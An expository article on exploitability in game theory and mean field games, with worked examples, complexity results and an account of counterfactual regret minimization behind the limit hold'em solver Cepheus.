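# Exploitability as a measure of distance from equilibrium in games and mean field games

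## Best responses, equilibria and the definition of exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from an equilibrium. It is how much a player could gain by switching to the best available strategy while everyone else keeps the same strategy. When no player can gain by switching, exploitability is zero and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists use the measure to score poker programs and other game-playing agents, and applied mathematicians use it to check computed solutions of mean field games, which model very large numbers of players.

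### Games and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. John Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), set out this form for any finite number of players and allowed them to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A strategy profile σ contains one strategy σᵢ for each player i, and σ₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone except i. The payoff uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff, the average over all combinations of actions, weighted by their probabilities when the players choose independently.

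The same terms apply to games with many moves, such as poker. In these games, a strategy assigns a probability to every action in every situation the player might face. It must assign the same probabilities in situations the player cannot tell apart, such as two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and suppose that an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mix, written (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the three actions earn:

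- rock: 1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · (−1) + 1/4 · 1 = 0
- paper: 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · (−1) = 0.25
- scissors: 1/2 · (−1) + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = −0.25

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the fixed strategies of everyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays Rock. A mixed strategy cannot earn more than the best single action, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. In a one-shot game, a player can therefore find a best response by computing the payoff of each action and choosing the action with the highest.

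A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player plays a best response to the others. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the profile in which both players choose each action a third of the time. Every action then earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. If both instead play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, either could do better by switching to paper, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

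The rock-paper-scissors profile above is not an equilibrium, but it is close to one. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy, so this one is a 0.25-equilibrium. Here ε is an amount of payoff, and setting it to zero gives the exact definition of an equilibrium.

### Combining the players' gains

The basic quantity is one player's deviation gain,

δᵢ(σ) = max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ),

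the payoff of a best response minus the payoff that the player gets now. It is never negative, because a player can always keep the current strategy. When both players use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), each earns 0 at present (the mix does no better than a tie on average against itself) and could earn 0.25 with paper, so δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.25.

Each player in a profile has a deviation gain, and researchers combine these gains into one number in different ways, all called exploitability. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, takes the largest gain. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes an open-source software library for learning in games, calls the sum of the gains NashConv and their average exploitability. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use both names for the sum. Sandholm's later paper with Kim uses exploitability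 for the average. For the rock-paper-scissors profile, the largest gain and the average are both 0.25 and the sum is 0.5, so confusing the sum with either of the others introduces a factor-of-two error even in this simple game. From here on, exploitability of a profile means the average gain and NashConv means the sum.

The largest, average and total gain can be converted into one another because no gain is negative. With n players, the largest gain is at least the average and at most the total. Fan and Farina (2026) state in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that if the average gain is at most ε, the largest is at most nε, so the profile is an nε-equilibrium. For two players, Kim and Sandholm (2026) give the same rule in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* as "exploitability ε means a 2ε-equilibrium". The factor n is needed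 because one player may have the entire gain.

| If this quantity equals ε | Largest gain | Average gain (exploitability) | Sum of gains (NashConv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | ε | from ε/n to ε | from ε to nε |
| Average gain | from ε to nε | ε | nε |
| Sum of gains | from ε/n to ε | ε/n | ε |

NashConv and the average gain don't show how the gains from deviating are distributed among the players. For example, each player might be able to gain 0.1 in one three-player profile, while in another, one player can gain 0.3 and the others nothing. Both profiles have an average gain of 0.1 and a NashConv of 0.3, but the first is a 0.1-equilibrium and the second is only a 0.3-equilibrium.

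The term ε-equilibrium also varies in meaning. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) requires the two players' gains together to be at most ε, which can be up to twice as strict as the usual limit of ε on each player's gain. Exploitability scales with the payoffs, so doubling the stakes doubles it. Poker researchers often quote it in thousandths of a blind (a forced bet) per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduced published poker results, had to put everything on a single scale to make meaningful comparisons. Where payoffs are not chips or money, the scale itself may be unreliable. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, describe turning people's preferences into numerical payoffs as delicate and time-consuming. Any error in those payoffs carries over into the exploitability.

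Exploitability is useful because checking a profile is much easier than finding an equilibrium. Fast algorithms find equilibria in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other two-player games, and in games with more players, the problem is PPAD-hard, a class of problems with no known fast general algorithm. Checking a profile requires only one best response per player, with everyone else's strategy held fixed, and a linear program can compute these in a sequential game of moderate size. Ganzfried tested three-player Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with one card each and one round of betting. An exact solver took 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck but had not finished after eight hours with a five-card deck. For the five-card game, Ganzfried could still calculate that no player could gain more than 0.0016 by deviating from the profile that an approximate method produced.

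In the same experiment, Ganzfried used a gradient method to minimize either the sum or the maximum of the players' deviation gains. Minimizing the sum gave a largest gain of 0.0016, while minimizing the maximum gave 0.0236, almost fifteen times larger. The maximum switches abruptly from one player to another as the profile changes, which gives a gradient method poor directions to follow. The sum and the maximum are zero at exactly the same profiles, so the search can minimize the smoother sum instead.

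### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In most games, a small exploitability means only that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. A player can still lose if others change theirs. For example, suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose "left" and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium with exploitability zero, but a player who stays with left earns nothing if the other switches to right.

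Two-player zero-sum games, in which u₂ = −u₁, are different. The minimax theorem gives every finite game of this kind a value v. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most v. For player 2 the value is −v. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0. Since no strategy can guarantee more than the value, the natural way to judge a single strategy σ₁ is by how far its worst case falls below it:

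e₁(σ₁) = v − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

Ganzfried notes that this is the traditional meaning of exploitability, from which the versions for many players developed. It follows from the definition that σ₁ earns at least v − e₁(σ₁) against any opponent. For example, the mix (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has exploitability 0.25, so it loses at most 0.25 a round on average, even to an opponent who knows the mix and always plays paper. This guarantee requires no assumption about the opponent's skill or intentions, which explains its appeal for poker programs that must face unknown opponents. However, it is only a lower bound on earnings. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors has exploitability 0 but earns an average of 0 against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

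A strategy's exploitability e₁ is a different quantity from the same player's deviation gain δ₁. Suppose player 1 always plays rock and player 2 always plays paper. Player 1 could gain 2 by switching to scissors, which raises the payoff from −1 to 1, and player 2 can gain nothing. But each strategy has a worst-case payoff of −1, and so an exploitability of 1. The largest deviation gain is 2 and the larger exploitability is 1, so the traditional two-player definition and the largest-gain definition can give different values for the same profile.

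The sums always agree. Writing out NashConv for a zero-sum game gives

NashConv(σ) = [max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − u₁(σ)] + [max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ₁, σ₂′) − u₂(σ)].

The current payoffs u₁(σ) and u₂(σ) add up to zero and drop out. Replacing u₂ by −u₁ turns the remaining maximum over player 2's strategies into a minimum of u₁:

NashConv(σ) = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − min over σ₂′ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂′).

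Researchers in optimisation call the right-hand side the duality gap. Its first term is player 1's highest expected payoff against σ₂, which is at least v, and its second term is player 1's lowest expected payoff from playing σ₁, which is at most v. The value of the game therefore lies between them, and NashConv is the width of the interval. When both players use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5. The distances from v to the lower and upper ends are e₁(σ₁) and e₂(σ₂), so NashConv is also their sum.

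*Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that finding the value v of a game is in general as hard as solving the game, but v cancels from the sum, so two best responses are enough to compute exploitability. *RSD-Poker* (2026) uses this cancellation to check its arithmetic in a small poker game, where the sum of the two best-response values must equal the NashConv computed by subtracting the current payoffs. If the payoffs add up to a constant k instead of zero, the formula in *OpenSpiel* subtracts k from the sum before halving it.

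The identity also shows that the average bounds a player's losses. A player who switches seats every game, as poker players do, and plays σ₁ in one seat and σ₂ in the other earns on average at least half of (v − e₁) + (−v − e₂). This equals −(e₁ + e₂)/2, or minus the exploitability of the profile. If a pair of strategies has a published exploitability of ε, the player therefore loses at most ε per game on average over both seats. In one particular seat, the player's average payoff can be as much as 2ε below the value of that seat, because one of the two strategies might account for all of the exploitability.

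In zero-sum games, the duality gap is also a convex function of the pair of strategies, a known result that *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) relies on. The gap is convex because its first term is a maximum of functions that are linear in σ₂, its second is minus a minimum of functions that are linear in σ₁, and both operations produce convex functions. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a method that keeps lowering the gap cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. Exploitability is not convex for general games, so this guarantee does not extend to them.

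### The Nikaido–Isoda function

The idea of adding up what each player could gain alone is older than the names for it. It goes back to Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, a paper that appeared five years after Nash's. Their function compares a current profile x with a profile y of proposed replacements. In terms of rewards it reads

Ψ(x, y) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

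Each term of Ψ(x, y) is the change in player i's payoff if i alone moves from xᵢ to yᵢ. Since yᵢ occurs only in player i's term, maximizing Ψ(x, y) over y splits into a separate best-response problem for each player, and the maximum is exactly NashConv. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian, 2025) writes the function with costs and calls this maximum a gap function. The maximum is zero at the equilibria and positive everywhere else.

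NashConv adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies fixed. It does not measure the total improvement if all players switched together. In the rock-paper-scissors example, NashConv is 0.5, but if both players switch to paper at once, they tie and neither gains anything.

Because NashConv is the maximum of Ψ(x, y) over y, an equilibrium can be sought by choosing x to make that maximum as small as possible, though this optimisation problem is difficult. The maximum, viewed as a function of x, is called the gap function, and it usually has kinks where a player's best response jumps from one strategy to another. Marrinan and colleagues smooth these kinks by subtracting a penalty (α/2)‖x − y‖², with α > 0, from Ψ before maximising. When each player's cost is smooth and is convex in that player's own strategy, the penalty leaves a single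 best response, which makes the gap function differentiable without changing its zeros.

### Mean field games

As the number of players grows, these definitions become unwieldy. A profile for a city of commuters would list a strategy for each of them, and each commuter's best response would depend on everyone else's strategy. Mean field games, which Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Caines and Malhamé introduced in 2006 and 2007, avoid this problem by taking the limit of infinitely many identical, anonymous players. Each player's payoff depends on the others only through μ, the distribution of the population over actions or positions, so one representative player facing μ stands for everyone. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin et al., 2024) surveys the field and the algorithms for solving such games.

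Let J(π′, μ) be the expected reward of a player who follows policy π′ (a strategy, in the usual language of this field) while the population has distribution μ, and let μ^π be the distribution that arises when everyone follows π. The exploitability of π is

φ(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π).

In a mean field game, the exploitability φ(π) is the most a single player can gain by deviating while the rest of the population plays π. If φ(π) = 0, then π is a best response to the distribution it produces, so it is a mean field equilibrium. All players are identical and can gain the same amount, so the largest gain equals the average gain, and φ(π) ≤ ε makes π an ε-equilibrium without any factor of n. NashConv has no direct counterpart because it sums the players' gains, and a sum over infinitely many players would be meaningless.

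The survey by Laurière and colleagues includes a one-shot crowd version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. If everyone cooperates with probability c, a fraction c of the population cooperates, so a cooperator earns 3c − (1 − c) = 4c − 1 and a defector earns 4c. The average payoff is c(4c − 1) + (1 − c)4c = 3c. The best response is to defect, which earns 4c, so the exploitability is φ = 4c − 3c = c, the probability of cooperating. The only equilibrium is therefore universal defection, which gives everyone a payoff of 0, while universal cooperation gives everyone 3 but has exploitability 1. A low φ means that players can gain little by deviating, but it doesn't measure how well the population does.

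The calculation kept c fixed when the deviator switched to defection, and this is where mean field games differ from games with finitely many players. With N players, each one makes up 1/N of the action distribution. If ten players all cooperate and one switches to defection, the cooperating share falls to 0.9 and the defector earns 3.6, a gain of 0.6. With a thousand players, the defector earns 3.996 and gains 0.996. In the limit, a single player has no effect on the distribution, so the share stays at 1 and the gain is 1. The formula for φ therefore has μ^π in both terms, since the deviator changes policy but still faces the population that π generates.

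Most applications involve movement over time. Each player then has a state, such as a position, and a policy gives the probability π_t(a|x) of taking action a in state x at time t. Starting from a known initial distribution μ₀, the population evolves by

μ_{t+1}(y) = Σₓ μ_t(x) Σₐ π_t(a|x) p(y | x, a, μ_t),

where p is the probability of moving from x to y. Individual paths may be random, but over infinitely many players the randomness averages out and the sequence of distributions is certain. This sequence is μ^π, and a player's total reward J adds up the rewards r(x, a, μ_t) collected along the way.

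Computing φ(π) takes three steps. The first pushes the population forward under π to obtain μ^π. With the crowd's movements settled, the deviating player faces an ordinary decision problem with no other decision-makers in it, and the next step solves that problem backwards from the end:

V_t(x) = maxₐ [ r(x, a, μ_t) + Σ_y p(y | x, a, μ_t) V_{t+1}(y) ].

Averaging V₀ over the initial distribution gives the best-response reward. The last step is to evaluate π against the same crowd and subtract its reward from the best-response reward. The procedure doesn't use the equilibrium, so researchers can compute a policy's exploitability even when the equilibrium is unknown.

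The survey by Laurière and colleagues compares exploitability with another measure, how far the distribution moves between one round of an algorithm and the next. Some algorithms take smaller and smaller steps by design, so these movements shrink whether or not the algorithm is approaching an equilibrium. Exploitability avoids this problem because it tests the current policy against the definition of equilibrium, but each test requires solving a full decision problem. When that takes too much computation, the survey describes a substitute that compares π only with a finite list of other policies, such as those from earlier rounds. The substitute can miss the best deviation, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A large value therefore proves that π is not close to being a best response, but a small value is only weak evidence that it is.

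Even an exact φ measures reward, not the distance between policies. Whether a small φ means that π is near an equilibrium depends on how rewards respond to the crowd, and in particular on monotonicity conditions, which hold, for example, when crowding makes a place less attractive.

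## A small matrix game: low exploitability far from equilibrium

A strategy can earn almost as much as an equilibrium strategy without sharing any actions with it. For example, suppose the row player in a zero-sum game has three actions, A, B and C, which give it payoffs of 1, 1 − δ and 0 regardless of what the column player does, where δ is a small positive number. Every column strategy is then a best response, and the row player's only equilibrium strategy is to always play A.

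Suppose the row player always plays B instead. They could gain δ by switching to A, and the column player can gain nothing, so NashConv is δ and exploitability, the average of the two gains, is δ/2. Both shrink towards zero as δ does, but the total variation distance between always playing B and the equilibrium strategy of always playing A stays at 1, the largest possible value. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one strategy into another.

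For a row player who chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the gain from switching to A is

1 − [a + (1 − δ)b] = δb + c,

and the distance from the equilibrium strategy is b + c. With δ = 0.001, some typical strategies compare as follows.

| Row player's strategy | Gain from switching to A | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| A 99.9% of the time, C 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
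| Always B | 0.001 | 1 |
| Always C | 1 | 1 |

Always playing B has the same exploitability as playing C once in a thousand rounds, but it is a thousand times further from the equilibrium.

The two formulas show that the gain is never more than the distance and never less than δ times the distance. Every finite game has a similar upper limit, because payoffs change gradually with the players' probabilities, so a profile very near an equilibrium leaves little to gain. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) bounds both quantities for games in which players share resources that become less rewarding as more players use them. After t rounds of its learning method, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium is at most of order t^(−2/3), so the expected distance is at most of order t^(−1/3), and the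 largest deviation gain has a bound of the same order. When δ is tiny, the lower limit is close to zero, so a small gain doesn't guarantee a small distance.

Researchers disagree about which distance matters. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, prefer the gap in payoffs and write that total variation "has no strategic interpretation". The gap is zero exactly at equilibria, as they point out, and so is the distance to the set of equilibria, so this property favours neither measure. The better argument for payoffs is that a player who always plays B gives up only δ, and a player who cares about winnings need not care how far B is from equilibrium. Distance in strategy matters when someone uses the equilibrium as a prediction. A forecaster who accepted B as a near-equilibrium would expect everyone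 to play an action that nobody plays in equilibrium. Even then, a forecaster whose payoff estimates are off by more than δ cannot tell from them whether A or B is the better action.

### Scale and normalization

Exploitability scales with the payoffs, so a raw value can't be interpreted without knowing their range. With δ = 0.001, multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 raises the gain from leaving B to 1, although the players' preferences are unchanged. Dividing the original payoffs by 1,000 lowers that gain to 0.000001, and even a player who always plays C, the worst strategy available, can then gain only 0.001 by switching.

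The usual remedy is to divide exploitability by the payoff range, the largest payoff minus the smallest. Always playing B then has exploitability 0.001 in all three versions of the game, but its distance from the equilibrium is still 1. No rescaling can change this distance, because rescaling payoffs doesn't change the strategies. It also multiplies every strategy's gain by the same factor, so B's gain remains a thousandth of C's.

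Papers also use different payoff scales. Fiegel and colleagues set losses between 0 and 1, while *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses payoffs between −1 and 1 for matrix games. Rescaling a game from the first interval to the second doubles its exploitability. Dividing by the payoff range also makes the result depend on payoffs that players avoid. If C's payoff were −999 instead of 0, the range would grow from 1 to 1,000 and B's normalized gain would fall from 0.001 to 0.000001, although the choice between A and B would be the same.

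### Distance when only rankings are known

When there are no trustworthy payoffs to normalize and each player can only rank their own actions, given what the others do, Gemp and colleagues propose another measure of error. If the others randomize, the player's ranking against each combination of their actions counts as a ballot, weighted by that combination's probability, and a voting rule determines the best responses. The player's error is the distance from their strategy to the nearest best response. With one natural choice of distance, this is the total probability the player puts on actions that lose the vote.

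In the three-action game, A wins every ballot. Always playing B and always playing C both have an error of 1, and the mixture with 0.1% on C has an error of 0.001. These match the last column of the table because the row player's best response never changes. In other games the measure can behave very differently from distance to equilibrium. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock with probability 0.34 and the other two actions with probability 0.33 each. The profile is within 0.007 of the equilibrium for each player, and the deviation gain is only 0.01. But paper is now the only best response, and since each player puts 0.67 on the other actions, the error is 0.67. At the exact equilibrium, where all three actions tie, it drops to 0. (Under the Borda count, which awards 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the ballots produce the same best responses as payoffs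 of 1, 0 and −1.)

Gemp and colleagues note that their measure can jump in this way, and they smooth it by randomly perturbing the other players' strategies before the vote. They also calculate how much a guarantee weakens when only rankings are available instead of payoffs. Fictitious play, in which players repeatedly best-respond to the average of past play, comes within 1/2 of an equilibrium in two-player games when payoffs are available, non-negative and sum to 1 over a player's actions. With rankings alone, the guarantee weakens to 3/4.

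### An error bound for zero-sum matrix games

In two-player zero-sum matrix games, low exploitability does imply closeness to equilibrium, but only up to a constant that depends on the game. For every such game there is a number κ > 0 such that, for every profile σ,

distance from σ to the set of equilibria ≤ NashConv(σ) / κ.

Optimization researchers call this an error bound. In the three-action game κ equals δ, so the distance is at most 1/δ times NashConv, or 2/δ times exploitability. Always playing B attains this bound exactly.

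The reason is that NashConv in a zero-sum game is a maximum of finitely many linear functions. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces and reaches zero only at the equilibria. There are finitely many pieces, so there is a smallest slope at which the graph rises away from the equilibrium set, and this slope is κ. A curved function such as x² has no such minimum slope. Its value is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 from its lowest point, and only 0.000001 at a distance of 0.001.

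Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm proved the bound for matrix games in 2008. Wei and colleagues note that the proof extends to any game with linear payoffs and strategy sets with flat sides, even if the game has many equilibria. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) applies a closely related condition to sequential zero-sum games, which include two-player poker.

The bound also explains why some algorithms converge quickly. Wei and colleagues studied a method in which both players repeatedly adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoff, using the latest direction as a forecast of the next. They proved an upper bound on the distance to the equilibrium set that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. When the error-bound constant is small, the number of steps in this guarantee grows like one over its square, so the guarantee is weak in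 games where exploitability is a poor guide to distance. In tests on random games with 32 actions per player, the distance fell exponentially. The result can fail when the strategy sets have curved boundaries, and Wei and colleagues give an example in which the distance shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, show that κ can be arbitrarily close to zero even when each player has three actions and there is a single equilibrium, in which both players use every action. In their game each player picks 1, 2 or 3. If the picks match, one player pays the other γ, 2γ or 1 respectively, and otherwise nothing changes hands. In equilibrium both players pick the three numbers in the proportions 2 : 1 : 2γ, so with γ = 0.01 they pick 3 less than 1% of the time. Suppose the payer always picks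 1 and the receiver always picks 3. The payer pays nothing and cannot do better, while the receiver could gain 0.01 by switching to 1. NashConv is therefore 0.01, but the receiver's strategy is more than 0.99 away from its equilibrium strategy.

Anagnostides and Sandholm trace a small κ to three features of the equilibrium, for games that have only one:

- an action that the equilibrium uses with very low probability, such as picking 3 in the matching game;
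- an unused action that is almost as good as the ones in use, such as B;
- payoffs that barely determine the probabilities with which the players should mix.

All three depend on the equilibrium, so calculating κ this way requires solving the game first. A direct formula is harder to find, although *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm* (2010) derives the related constant for Gilpin and colleagues' algorithm from the payoff matrix.

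κ is very small only when the payoffs are delicately balanced. Anagnostides and Sandholm proved that if random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every payoff, the distance from a profile with NashConv ε to the equilibrium is very likely to be at most ε times a polynomial in the number of actions and 1/σ. However, this bounds the distance to the equilibrium of the noisy game. In the three-action game, noise much larger than δ can make B better than A and move the equilibrium to B. Mean field games have a comparable error bound under strong monotonicity, which a two-place congestion game will illustrate.

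### PPAD and FIXP

Outside zero-sum games, closeness in payoff and closeness in strategy lead to different computational problems. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) compares the problem of finding an ε-equilibrium with that of finding a profile whose probabilities are all within ε of those in some exact equilibrium.

Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. The standard problem in this class, End-of-the-Line, concerns an enormous network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. A small program computes any node's neighbours. Given one node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node must exist, but the path to it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding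 it.

With two players, the second problem is not much different. Every two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, so an algorithm can compute one exactly, and this is also PPAD-complete. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any chosen distance, some ε with only polynomially many digits is small enough that every ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is within that distance of an exact one. In the three-action game, for example, an ε below δ rules out always playing B, and it needs about as many digits as δ, which is already part of the game's description.

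Games with three or more players may have only irrational equilibria, so an algorithm can at best approximate them. Etessami and Yannakakis construct three-player games of size n with a single equilibrium, in which an ε-equilibrium can be at a distance of almost 1 from it even when ε is around 1/2^(2^(n^c)), for some constant c > 0. Writing out such an ε takes exponentially many digits. Etessami and Yannakakis compare such an ε-equilibrium to a physical system that is only slightly out of balance and yet far from any position where it would come to rest.

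To describe the harder problem, they introduced the class FIXP. It contains the problems of finding a fixed point, meaning a point that a function maps to itself, where the function uses addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's existence proof builds such a function, whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria. Finding an equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. If the function cannot multiply or divide variables, the class reduces to PPAD. Multiplication can produce tiny numbers, since starting from 1/2 and squaring n times gives 1/2^(2^n).

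With three players, approximating even one probability of an equilibrium to within any fixed error below 1/2 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. It has been an open problem since the 1970s whether that question is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking an ε-equilibrium takes only one best response per player, but no comparably simple test is known for closeness to an exact equilibrium. Exploitability can therefore certify that a strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium, but in general not that it is close to an exact one.

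### Hardness results after the refutation of ETH

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is a fixed constant, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player in about n^(log n) steps. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Researchers have argued that no algorithm can do much better, but they relied on unproven assumptions, one of which has now turned out to be false.

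The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with faster algorithms and computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's work appears in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes at most 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

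The results that lose their support are those that assumed ETH itself. They concern ε-equilibria with an extra property:

- a total payoff close to the best possible;
- the highest or lowest payoff for a particular player;
- the use of only certain listed actions.

ETH implied that no algorithm for these problems could be substantially faster than n^(log n). The refutation of ETH removes that argument but does not supply a faster algorithm. A polynomial-time algorithm for the total-payoff problem would still solve SAT in about 2^(√n) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far faster than the new algorithms. The weaker assumption that 3-SAT needs 2^(n^(1−o(1))) steps would imply nearly the same lower bound, and OpenAI's algorithm is consistent with that assumption.

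In 2016, Aviad Rubinstein showed that finding any ε-equilibrium, for some fixed ε, takes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) steps if "ETH for PPAD" holds. This almost matches the running time of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm. ETH for PPAD is the hypothesis that End-of-the-Line takes 2^(Ω̃(n)) steps on an input of size n, where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a power of log n. Rubinstein used this assumption because 3-SAT is a poor starting point for the problem, since an ε-equilibrium always exists whereas a 3-SAT formula may have no solution.

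The refutation of ETH gives a faster algorithm for End-of-the-Line, but not one fast enough to refute this hypothesis. A formula with O(n) variables can express the condition that a node is the end of a path, so the new 3-SAT algorithm also solves End-of-the-Line in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. This would refute a stricter version of the hypothesis that required 2^(cn) steps. But the exponent is smaller than n by less than a factor of log n, which the tilde allows. ETH for PPAD and Rubinstein's conclusion therefore still stand as stated. An algorithm for 3-SAT that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute the hypothesis.

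The hypothesis has nevertheless lost some of its appeal, because it was modelled on one that proved false. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* had already called it a "strong, new conjecture". That paper's lower bounds for finding equilibria don't rely on such conjectures, but they cover only one family of algorithms.

PPAD-completeness does not depend on ETH. Chen, Deng and Teng (2006), in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, proved it for two-player games when ε shrinks polynomially with the number of actions, which implies that no fast algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD has one. The refutation also does not make any equilibrium easier to compute in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

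## Heads-up limit hold'em: an exact certificate for a whole poker game

These hardness results do not apply to two-player zero-sum games, where the main obstacle is size. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved the two-player, fixed-bet form of Texas hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. No one had previously solved a game with hidden information that people play competitively, apart from games simple enough to solve by hand.

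Each of the two players holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. There are four rounds of betting, with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. The game can reach 3.16 × 10^17 states, but a player can't tell apart states that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A group of states that a player can't tell apart is called an information set. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits.

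Two-player Kuhn poker is a small example. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts in one chip, and either may bet one more. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet doesn't know whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two states form one information set, so the player must call with the same probability in both.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Cepheus learned by playing against itself and reducing its regret. A player's average regret is how much more per round they would have earned against the same opponents by always using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight. Tracking the regret of every strategy is impossible in poker. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 strategies that don't randomise.

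*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which avoids this problem by tracking regret separately for each action at each information set. CFR weights every payoff by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to that point. The regret is called "counterfactual" because this weighting treats the player as having deliberately tried to get there.

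Suppose a player holds the queen, and the opponent always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so the king has a weight of 0.5 and the jack 0.25. The chance of holding the queen scales the values of both actions equally, so it can be left out. Folding loses one chip in either case, so its value is −0.75. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so its value is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

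If the player currently calls half the time, the value is −0.625. The regret for calling is 0.125 and the regret for folding is −0.125. CFR adds these regrets to running totals and sets the next strategy by regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its total regret and ignores negative totals. If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability. Here the player will always call in the next round.

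Now suppose the opponent has stopped bluffing with the jack. Calling is now worth −1 and folding −0.5, so the regret for folding rises by 0.5 and the regret for calling stays the same. The totals become 0.375 for folding and 0.125 for calling, so the player next folds three quarters of the time.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets, so reducing regret at each decision reduces it overall. After T rounds, the average regret is at most Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

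CFR outputs the average of the strategies from all rounds, because the strategy in any one round may still oscillate. At each information set, the average weights each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own earlier actions under that strategy would lead there. With this weighting, the average strategy σ̄ has exactly the same expected winnings as picking one of the T past strategies at random before the hand and following it throughout.

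### From regret to exploitability

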